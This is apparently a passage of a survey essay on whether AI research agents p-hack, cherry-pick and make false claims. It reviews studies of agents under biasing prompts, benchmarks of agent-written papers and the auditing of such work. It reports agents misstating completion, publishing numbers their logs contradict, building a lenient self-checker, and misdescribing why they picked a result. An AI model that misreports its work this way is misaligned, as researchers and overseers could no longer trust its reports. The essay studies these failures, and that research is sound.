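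The estimates grew more when the research design left the analyst more freedom. In a randomised experiment, the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance, so adjusting for age or income usually changes the estimate very little. In an observational study, the choice of comparison group or background variables can change it a lot. By the best-of-many calculation, an agent that reports the largest of 50 independent estimates overstates the effect by an average of 2.25 times their standard deviation. If that standard deviation is a tenth of the standard error, the search adds about 0.2 standard errors, which rarely changes a conclusion. If the two are equal, it adds 2.25 standard errors, enough to make an estimate of zero significant.

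### Choosing methods and reaching a verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the 73 teams' task to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. They analyse the agents' work at two levels. At the design level, an analyst chooses the measures, countries, statistical model and robustness checks. At the verdict level, the analyst uses the resulting estimates to reach a conclusion about the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues want variety at the design level, because it shows how far the result depends on the method, but discipline at the verdict level, because otherwise an analyst could pick whichever conclusion they preferred from the varied results.

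A decision rule fixed in advance makes an analysis harder to bend. In one of Claude Code's plans, for example, the hypothesis counted as supported if at least four of six survey questions showed a significant negative effect. Suppose immigration has no effect on any of the six answers and the tests are independent. Each test then has a 2.5% chance of a significant negative result, so four or more will occur in fewer than one in 100,000 studies. If one such result were enough, the hypothesis would count as supported in 14% of studies. An analyst who has already seen the estimates can therefore change the verdict just by choosing a different rule.

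Each agent completed 20 runs under each of three instructions. The first was neutral. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favoured tougher immigration laws. The third told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align" with the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

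| Agent | Neutral | Suggested opinion | Told to select supportive results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The suggested opinion barely changed the estimates. Both agents' average effect went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the opinion. By contrast, human teams opposed to immigration averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. The agents changed their methods, but not in the ways that distinguish human teams with different views on immigration. For example, Claude Code added countries and simplified its models, while Codex made its models more elaborate. The evidence on verdicts is weaker, because Claude Code's rise from two runs to five could easily be chance, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a real increase of that size.

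The instruction to select supportive results had a much larger effect on Claude Code, raising its share of favourable verdicts from 10% to 90%. Its estimates changed far less. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias enters when the agent gives its verdict, not when it produces its estimates.

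That description is accurate, but it doesn't mean the statistics were sound. The estimate figures cover every model an agent ran, and Claude Code ran about 53 per attempt under the neutral instruction. An agent that runs the same 53 models but bases its conclusion on the favourable ones is p-hacking in the ordinary sense, and averaging over all 53 will hide it.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts to Claude Code leaving out its decision rule. Eleven of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule under the neutral instruction, and eight did under the instruction to select. Their counts also show how runs with and without a rule turned out:

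| Claude Code's plan | Supported, neutral instruction | Supported, told to select |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains a decision rule | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |
| Contains no decision rule | 2 of 9 | 10 to 12 of 12 |

Three missing rules cannot account for a change this large. If runs with and without a rule had kept their original rates of support, the total would have risen only from two runs to about three. Support rose steeply in both groups, and most of the runs that wrote down a rule still reached the verdict the user wanted. The more important change is probably that the agent stopped applying its rules. Under the neutral instruction, it quoted a rule from its plan in ten of the 20 conclusions, but under the instruction to select, it did so in only two. Three runs also loosened their criterion. One of them replaced the primary test in its plan, which was not significant, with a count of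 how many estimates pointed in the right direction. A rule fixed beforehand therefore helps only if somebody checks that the conclusion follows it.

Codex hardly responded to the same instruction, but it more often adopted rules under which a significant negative effect of either the stock or the flow of immigrants would count as support, so a false positive could arise in two ways instead of one. The contrast between the agents makes it hard to generalize about AI agents from this experiment. Claude Code's behaviour is also not clearly sycophancy, because it was following the user's instruction about what to select. No one has given human researchers the same instruction, so nobody knows whether they would comply less often.

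### Analyses that pass an audit

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested whether a check of agents' methods would catch results produced by complying with such instructions. They used 4,946 analyses by agents running two Claude and two Qwen models. The agents worked on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers take longer to finish a task, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate for each question, so agents could not disagree simply because they were measuring different things.

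Another agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, then audited the full record of each run. It rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results or a wrongly defined quantity. Even among the analyses that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. The agents had made different but reasonable choices about how many background variables to include, how to calculate standard errors and how to combine election years.

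Bertran and colleagues tested five framings. They described the hypothesis as implausible, presented it neutrally, described it as plausible, told the agent to look for support by conventional means, or pressed it to maximise the support in any way it could. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. The share of analyses in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher under the most insistent framing than under the most sceptical one for the television question, and 66 points higher for the programming question.

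The audit rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder framings, but 53% and 57% under the two that told the agent to seek support. More than 40% of runs under those two framings still passed, although the auditor could read every step the agent had taken. The rejections narrowed the gap in conclusions, especially for the programming question, but did not close it. It is unclear from the paper whether the 34- and 66-point gaps were measured before or after the rejections.

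Different models given the same framing also often reached different conclusions on the football and programming questions. Trying several models and reporting the most convenient answer is therefore another forking path, and it takes very little effort to explore. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected its own model's analyses least often, 18% of the time compared with 48% for Qwen3 Coder. Those analyses may have been better, but the auditor may also have been more lenient towards work that resembled its own.

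One result fits poorly with Asher and colleagues' finding that flexible designs are easier to bend. Framing changed conclusions most on the programming question, even though the data came from a randomised trial, which normally leaves an analyst less room than a survey does. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the strength of the underlying effects may explain the difference between datasets. When a result is close to the threshold, a small change can reverse the verdict, whereas Asher and colleagues looked at the size of the estimates.

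### An effect that disappeared in newer models

These studies suggest that a user's opinion matters little unless it comes with an instruction, but Miao and colleagues found that an opinion alone can matter. They gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration, told all of them to analyse the data rigorously, and asked none of them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the hundred to report.

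The agents' reports followed their assigned beliefs. The gap between the camps was 2.0 percentage points, or 72% of the human gap. A smaller gap remained after the experimenters scrambled the data so that immigration had no relationship with welfare attitudes. Similar gaps appeared on questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and weight.

Miao and colleagues used the agents' complete logs to trace where the gap came from. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs obtained almost identical results. The difference grew over later rounds as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose which result to report. In one pair of runs, both agents saw small negative estimates from a simple regression. The agent opposed to immigration described them as showing less support for welfare. The agent in favour of immigration suspected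 that differences between countries had distorted the estimates, and added controls for them. Neither response is unreasonable on its own. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics read 40 of the reports without knowing that an AI had written them, and a majority found no major error in 31.

The disagreement with Alizadeh and colleagues may come partly from what each team measured. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs and looked at the single result each agent chose, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none and averaged all the estimates. That average would miss any bias in the final choice. The two teams also used different models.

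Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, separated these explanations by repeating Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment with the same prompts, a corrected version of the data and three models. The last column below gives the average z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) for agents opposed to immigration minus the average for agents in favour. A negative number means the reports followed the assigned beliefs.

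| Model | Opposed, reporting a significant negative effect | In favour, reporting a significant positive effect | Difference in z-statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | None | 0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | None | None | 0.2 |

The original result held up well with the older model but disappeared with the newer ones. The procedure was the same, so the change must come from the models. This doesn't show that newer models ignore opinions in general, because Gunsilius and colleagues repeated only one of the four questions. Researchers have discussed that question widely since the 73-team study, so newer models may have learned during training how the data behave or that analysts' opinions are an issue. A fairer test would use an obscure dataset on a subject that nobody has linked to bias.

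### Asked only for something compelling

The agents that ignored their assigned opinions were still not careful statisticians. Gunsilius and colleagues also simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, after six months and again after twelve. The researchers asked the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and let them choose the outcome, the subgroup and the adjustments.

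Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of these trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98% (97 of 99). An analyst who tested each of the 18 outcome measures once and reported the smallest p-value would find a significant result about 60% of the time if the measures were independent, which is close to Opus 5.5's rate. An analyst would need the equivalent of 76 independent tests to reach 98%, so GPT-6-Luna must have searched through subgroups and specifications as well as outcomes.

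The false findings came from agents choosing an analysis after seeing the results, though each analysis was sound in itself. Gunsilius and colleagues took code that agents had written for a version of the trial in which the programme did raise employment, and ran it on new data with no effects. The code found a significant effect 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as a valid test should.

To measure that choice, the researchers replayed the agent on many smaller samples drawn from the same data. They ran the original analysis on each sample, then let a fresh agent choose its own. An agent that picks an analysis for scientific reasons should pick it about as often whether or not it gives a small p-value. In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of samples where that analysis gave a p-value at least as small as before, but in 0.3% of the others.

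An agent can cherry-pick a result without taking the user's side. Gunsilius and colleagues, posing as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding to lead a policy brief. The agent reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to think the government should support the unemployed (p = 0.012), a result the think tank probably would not have wanted. It had run the same regression on six welfare questions and picked this one because it had "the clearest negative estimate". In repeated runs, 13 of 20 agents writing for the pro-immigration user led with this analysis, as did 11 of 20 writing for an anti-immigration user.

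The agent had described its extra regressions in the log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The replays contradict this, because the agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 samples where the result looked at least as strong as before, but in only 32 of 500 where it looked weaker. An agent's explanation for choosing an analysis is therefore poor evidence about whether the results influenced that choice.

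GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were both asked for the most statistically compelling finding in data from a well-known study of minimum wages in fast-food restaurants. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 committed to the same specification regardless of how the result looked.

The prompt limits what the experiment shows about honesty. Asking for a compelling finding is arguably asking for a search, so the agents may have done as they were told. The prompt also encouraged them to discuss how exploratory the finding was, so a careful reader might have discounted the p-value. Still, the request is realistic, because few researchers would think of it as an instruction to p-hack, and the outcome was worse than in the tests by Asher and colleagues, where users openly demanded significance from the agents.

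### Pressure to doubt, and pressure to confirm

Most of these experiments push agents towards finding an effect, but Balani and Panda also pushed a model away from one. They gave it a summary of a study's results and asked for an interpretation in one of four ways: neutrally, with a request for honesty, with an instruction to find every possible sign of significance, or with an instruction to be as critical as possible. They used four invented summaries and collected 30 responses for each combination of summary and prompt, 480 in all. Another model judged whether the conclusion in each response was wrong.

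| What the results contained | Wrong conclusion, neutral request | Told to find significance | Told to be brutally critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A real effect | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| A difference that another variable explained | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, with enough data to tell | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, with too little data to tell | 3% | 100% | 70% |

When told to be critical, the model almost always rejected a real effect. It reported the numbers correctly but treated the sample size or the consistency of the results as grounds for suspicion. Asking an agent to attack a finding, a common safeguard, may therefore produce criticism even when the finding is sound.

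Most of the responses behind the 100% in the last row made nearly the opposite error to p-hacking. They declined to claim an effect, but called the result a credible null when the study was too small to tell. The 936 agents made the same error in most of their negative abstracts. Where another variable explained the difference, the model never gave in to pressure for a result, perhaps because the summary made the problem plain. Each type of result had only one summary, so the 30 responses in a cell show how consistently the model read that summary, not how it would read similar ones.

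Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested fourteen models on simulated hospital merger data, for which they knew the true effect on prices. They call a model intelligent if it reaches the right conclusion under a neutral request, and say it has integrity if it keeps that conclusion when the request hints at a preferred answer. The models most often right under neutral requests were often the ones whose conclusions changed most in response to hints. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can find several defensible analyses also has more ways to reach the answer the user seems to want. Because they knew the true effect, they could score a changed conclusion as a mistake, which is impossible with the immigration data.

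Expectations also matter when agents check existing research. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, which gives agents the original materials from 54 papers and asks them to reproduce the results. Claude Code completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and Codex 62.1%. Some tasks lack necessary data or code, and the agent has to notice. According to a blog post, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a prompt that led Codex to expect confirmation raised its accuracy on reproducible results from 62.1% to 74.1%, but cut its detection of irreproducible ones from 90% to 60%.

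If those figures are right, the prompt made Codex more inclined to confirm results without making it less capable. An agent that expects a result to reproduce may keep fixing errors it would otherwise have given up on, which helps if the result is reproducible and misleads if it isn't. A 12-point gain on reproducible results and a 30-point loss on irreproducible ones would raise overall accuracy as long as fewer than 29% of the results were irreproducible. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy could therefore adopt the prompt as an improvement, even though the agent missed four times as many irreproducible results with it.

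### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

In these studies, telling an agent to search for support usually changes its conclusions much more than telling it what someone believes. Asher, Alizadeh, Bertran and their colleagues found little or modest change when they suggested an opinion or called a hypothesis plausible. Miao and colleagues found large changes, as did Cunningham. Allen and Peterson found that hints were enough to change the conclusions of some capable models. Given the repetition by Gunsilius and colleagues, the choice of model is the most likely reason for at least part of this disagreement.

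The evidence for the training view is mixed. If GPT-6-Luna had a general tendency to please users, it should have offered the think tank a result it could use, and it did not. But the user had also asked for something compelling, and the agent supplied that nearly every time. It may have been trying to satisfy the request, or it may have picked the most striking number, as a mechanical selection rule would. The optimistic view is best supported for the newest models under neutral instructions, and poorly supported once a user asks for a finding instead of an answer.

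An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the result the user hopes for without telling the agent to search for it. The user would mention hoping for a positive effect, a negative effect, no effect or any significant result, or would express no hope. Half the datasets would contain a real effect. Every agent would run the same number of analyses, and the experimenters would record all the estimates, which one the agent put first and the agent's verdict.

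If training has taught agents to please users, the main result should shift in whichever direction the user hopes. If agents instead run many analyses and select the significant ones, they should report too many significant results whatever the user hopes for, and more of them as the number of analyses rises. If agents do neither, the user's hopes should make no difference and the false positive rate should stay near 5%.

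Detecting a rise in false positives from 5% to 15% with 80% probability takes about 140 datasets per condition, so twenty runs would not be enough. Each run needs a new dataset because repeated runs on the same one are affected by the same chance patterns. Testing five kinds of user with two kinds of data would require 1,400 analyses. At the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid, this would cost about $2,400 per model. Human analysts would cost far more, but the experiment would need some working under the same conditions to show whether agents bend an analysis more easily than the people they assist.

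## Whether stronger models make fewer false claims

If false claims are a temporary weakness, newer models should make fewer of them. The experiments with pressured agents had mixed results on this question, and the 2025 tests by Luo and colleagues used models that are now old. Several studies from the second half of 2026 test this better because they compare many recent models on the same research tasks.

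### 135 papers by nine agents

For one of these studies, *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted each follow-up. They received the original paper with its code and data, the scientists' conditions, and rules of conduct, including one that every number in the new paper must trace to a log. They had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times to let them check and improve their work. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 had at least one integrity defect.

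A defect is a fault that makes a paper untrustworthy whatever it reports. The researchers wrote a list of questions about defects for each task, and a GPT-6 Astra judge read each submission, including its code and logs, four times. A paper counted as free of defects only if it passed every question in at least three of the four readings. The most common defects were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85), and claims of work the agent had not done (68). Only two papers presented hard-coded results as if a program had computed them.

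| Agent | Papers without a defect | Integrity questions passed | Scientists' conditions passed | Papers with numbers that contradict the evidence | Papers that used held-out data in development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 13 | 4 |
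| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 14 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 12 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% | 13 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 11 | 2 |

This is the best evidence so far that the problem lessens as agents become more capable. The four agents that did best on the scientists' conditions also did best on integrity, in the same order. The two rankings differ among the weaker agents, where Claude Opus 5 met more of the scientists' conditions than Claude Opus 4.8 but passed fewer integrity questions. With only 15 papers per agent, the increases in defect-free papers from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could be due to chance. The drop in papers with contradictory figures, from 14 for Opus 5 to 5 for Opus 5.5, is much harder to attribute to chance.

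The improvement is also uneven. Numbers contradicted the evidence in 86% of the papers by the six weaker agents and in 18% of those by the three strongest. The use of held-out data in development, the defect closest to p-hacking, fell only from 20% to 11%, and the counts are too small to be sure it fell at all. It may also be more common than this, because required files or records were missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. These included training logs for each random seed and plans written before the evaluation, which a reader would need to tell whether a result was the best of several.

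*Beyond fabrication*, which re-analyses the same papers, reports hand checks of 256 numerical claims from 18 of them. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another run, metric or experiment. These errors look more like poor bookkeeping than invention, and a more capable model could plausibly make fewer of them.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see where the agents went wrong, and in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. For instance, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that used the program's list of runs instead of the original plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete while four planned experiments were missing, and the agent relied on the checker in later reviews.

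In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, saw that its method missed a target and did worse than the baseline on all three new materials, then wrote the paper around those outcomes. Lee and colleagues rightly count this as a failure to persist, but an agent that admits its method fell short has not made a false claim. A benchmark that rewards only success can therefore make an honest agent look weak.

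### When an agent reports that it has finished

*FrontierChallenge* (Apodex Team, 2026) requires less originality. Twelve models, including one of Apodex's own, attempted 97 research tasks with fixed data and a list of required results, files and figures. The best two configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, each completed 20 tasks in full. The best average partial score was 87.9 out of 100, so most of the work was nearly right but missed at least one requirement.

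Among the runs in Claude Code that did not pass, 75.5% still ended with a claim of completion. 科技行者's *AI科学家会撒谎吗* (2026), a Chinese article on the benchmark whose title means "Do AI scientists lie?", gives the comparison that makes this figure useful: agents claimed completion in 90.1% of the runs that did pass. The Claude Code runs passed about 12.5% of the time overall. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a task is complete, given that the agent says so, is

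(0.125 × 0.901) / (0.125 × 0.901 + 0.875 × 0.755) ≈ 0.146

The agent's announcement raises the probability from 12.5% to 14.6%, so it is worth almost nothing.

Agents claimed completion in 61.2% of the runs that scored below 50, and in more than 78% of those that scored higher but still failed. A stronger model could therefore make more false claims per failure without becoming less honest, because more of its failures are near misses. The pass mark is also strict, so an agent can fail because one value is missing from its report. Claiming success in that case is a much smaller error than reporting noise as a discovery.

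### Leaks that stronger models notice

Some false claims come from a technical mistake that a better model can recognise. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built prediction models and claimed a score for each, and the experimenters compared the claimed score with the true one. Each answer in the data covered 20 days, so answers for neighbouring periods overlapped. Agents that set aside random periods for validation therefore tested their models on answers that overlapped with the training data. Of the 28 runs that did this, 26 claimed a score more than 0.2 above the true one.

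Across seven versions of the task, Claude Sonnet made this mistake in 18 of 35 runs, Claude Opus in 5 runs and Claude Fable in none. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the leak and kept neighbouring periods apart. However, a run with Fable cost 15 times as much as one with Sonnet, and a sentence in the prompt requiring a gap between the training and validation periods also solved the problem. With that instruction, no agent's claim exceeded its true score by more than 0.049.

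*LeakBench* (2026) covers a similar mistake in medicine, where a model predicts a patient's outcome using information that becomes available only later. Among four language models small enough to run locally, the larger ones selected fewer variables that leaked such information, but none avoided the error. Two automated methods that maximised a validation score also selected leaking variables. A variable that reveals the outcome raises the score, so a search for the highest score tends to select it, and a faulty analysis can report better accuracy than a sound one.

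### Better experiments without better judgement of noise

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of agents' skill. It measured how well models design experiments and learn from them. On eight AI research tasks, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on a single processor. Each model was compared with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts working under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently, so on average it needed less than half the time to reach the same score. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

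An auditor based on Opus 5.5 found no cheating in the final submissions of four current models, including Opus 5.5 itself. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to their tasks and prompts, which they designed to discourage cheating. The model that designed the experiments also could not see the final scores, so it could not have selected on them the way The AI Scientist v2 did.

Even so, the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest human participants used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied from run to run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a change with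 no effect will appear to gain at least half a point 24% of the time. A researcher who never repeats a run will accept many such changes. This only wastes computing time in *TasteVal*, where a hidden test set supplies the final score, but an ordinary paper could report each of these changes as a finding.

More thinking may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep reasoning between experiments, it often predicted results and listed the conditions for stopping a run. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the confidence interval includes zero.

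Recent models can recognise poor methods in other people's work. *Tampered ML* (2026) paired research designs with copies containing a planted flaw, such as test data leaking into training, and asked models to pick the sounder one. An answer counted only if the model chose correctly with the pair in both orders, so two independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 78–79%. Yet all 30 papers that Opus 5 and Fable 5 wrote for Lee and colleagues had integrity defects. Recognising a sound method is therefore not enough to produce a sound paper, since choosing between two designs is easier than noticing a fault in one's own work hours into a project.

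*Beyond fabrication* cites a case study, InnovationEval, that is closer to deliberate p-hacking. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they knew they were doing this. Once the investigator removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

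Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on work that its own staff do. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026) tested their successors in November and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. A model's place on such an index is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust its research.

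None of the six models in the November test met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, they relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to decide when its own paper is ready. Stopping at the first attempt limits p-hacking because there are no other results to select from, but it encourages premature discovery claims because the agent has not tried to prove itself wrong.

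### Mathematics has a stricter check

In mathematics, an author can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails. Trying many times therefore does no harm, unlike in drug research, where someone who tests 1,000 useless drugs and reports the best result has found nothing. An AI model that discards 999 failed proofs and submits the one that passes has still proved the theorem.

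A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means what the author says it means, so people still have to confirm that. It also can't check whether the author has credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

Success in mathematics is weak evidence that models have become more careful. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index. But a checker would reject a reckless model's false proofs as reliably as a cautious model's. Experimental research has no equally complete check. A program can confirm that a number matches its log, but someone still has to judge whether the experiment tested the hypothesis, and only new data can show whether the result will hold up.

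### What repeated measurement would settle

One explanation for this mixed record is that models' skill is improving faster than their restraint. Fable 5.1's unrepeated seeds and the selection in InnovationEval fit this explanation. The financial study fits it less well, because its stronger models used their skill to avoid a false claim.

Harder tasks may also hide improvement. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, so that models had to devise their own measure of progress, both models they tested became roughly half as efficient. Claude Opus 5 often built its evaluation data from suitable public datasets, while the older Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, which often predicted the final score poorly. The newer model had better methods, but someone comparing its result on the harder version with an older model's result on the easier one could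 miss the improvement.

A strict pass mark can also make steady improvement look like no progress followed by a sudden jump, much like the results in *Into the Unknown*. Suppose a paper must pass 14 independent integrity questions to count as clean. An agent that passes each question 54% of the time will almost never produce a clean paper. If it passes each one 67% of the time, about 0.4% of its papers will be clean. That share rises to 23% at a pass rate of 90%, and to 75% at 98%.

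Results also depend on the grader. GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 papers in *Beyond fabrication* and gave its own the highest marks. A model from another developer regraded 30 of them and ranked the developers in the same order, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking, but it passed twice as many papers. Results can differ even more between studies. All 97 of Claude Opus 5's runs in *FrontierChallenge* passed an integrity check, whereas all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown* failed one. The two studies used different tasks and definitions of integrity, so it is unsafe to infer a trend by comparing them.

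Researchers could separate these explanations by giving each new model two sets of tasks, one that stays fixed and one that gets harder over time so that every generation solves about half of it. The same judges would grade all the papers, and people who did not know which model had written a paper would check a sample of its claims. Each model would also review other researchers' designs that contain the kinds of fault found in its own papers.

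If false claims became rarer on the fixed tasks but not on the harder ones, models would be improving while people gave them more difficult work. If models got better at finding faults in other people's designs but made them just as often in their own, the problem would be a lack of restraint. Fifteen papers per model would be too few, because an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in clean papers from 40% to 73%, the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, requires about 34 independent papers from each model. Counting false claims as well as defective papers would show smaller improvements sooner.

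## Whether reviewers can catch false findings, and what they must see

Lee and colleagues found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers using an AI judge that could compare each paper with the agent's code and logs. Reviewers at journals and conferences usually get only the paper, though they sometimes get the code too. Luo and colleagues measured how much this difference in access matters, using projects from the two AI scientist systems in their four experiments.

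The researchers looked for four faults: unsuitable benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misused metrics and post-hoc selection. For each fault they assembled 200 examples, half with the fault and half without. The systems had produced too few cases of leakage and metric misuse, so the researchers planted some by hand. To plant a leak, they added the test set to the training data in the code and edited the logs to match. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each project contained the fault, using either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

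| Fault | Paper alone: faulty projects flagged | Paper alone: sound projects flagged | With logs and code: faulty projects flagged | With logs and code: sound projects flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

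With only the paper, the auditor judged 51.4% of projects correctly. Half the projects were faulty, so random guessing would average 50%. The standard error over 800 judgements is about 1.8 percentage points, which makes the auditor's result indistinguishable from guessing. Its F1 score was 0.48, below the 0.67 it would have got by flagging every project. With the logs and code, it judged 74.0% of projects correctly and its F1 score rose to 0.75.

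The paper alone was so little help because most of these faults don't show in its text. A paper that reports the best of 50 runs can be identical to one that reports a single run. Data leakage is just as hard to see because the paper describes the split between training and test data that the author intended, not the one the code made. Unsuitable benchmarks are a partial exception because the paper names its datasets, and the auditor did slightly better than chance at detecting them.

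The auditor caught nearly 80% of faults, but even with the logs it also flagged 30% of sound projects. It looked for only one fault at a time, whereas a journal would want to check for all four. If the false alarms were independent, 77% of sound papers would be flagged at least once. A flag from such an auditor is therefore enough reason to look at the code but not to reject the paper.

The experiment may also overstate how well the auditor would do in practice. The auditor's instructions named the fault to look for and gave rules for detecting it, and a planted fault with matching logs may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. No human reviewers attempted the same task, so nobody knows how they would have done. A newer model would probably make better use of the logs, but no model can detect discarded runs from the paper alone if the paper doesn't mention them.

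### What reviewers notice without the logs

The organisers of Agents4Science 2025 audited the code behind the jailbreak-detection paper by Trehan and Chopra, which most organisers do not do. A human expert and two of the three AI reviewers gave the paper a 4, a borderline acceptance. The third AI reviewer gave it a 6, a strong acceptance, and identified no significant weaknesses.

An AI reviewer gave the most detailed criticism. It objected that the paper tested a non-standard variant of the method, left out detectors that examine the content of a prompt, and used a questionable calibration procedure. The human expert thought most of the comparisons were with simple methods and wanted tests against stronger defences. These comments are useful, but they all concern what the paper contained. None of the reviews, as Trehan and Chopra summarise them, mentions that the evaluating agent had overlooked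 degenerate outputs until a person stepped in, which the reviewers had no way to know.

Authors also had to fill in a checklist on how much of the work AI had done. Trehan and Chopra put the writing in the top category, at least 95% AI, and described the human part as a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing. In their later account, people did more of the editing, including toning down the draft's claims. Both descriptions may be sincere, but a reader of the checklist would not learn that the system's draft had overstated its results.

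Many conferences now receive AI-written reviews whether they want them or not. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. A detection tool classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The researchers also had AI agents review 60 of the papers. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with those of human reviewers. Agreement between AI reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because they may be responding to the same superficial features.

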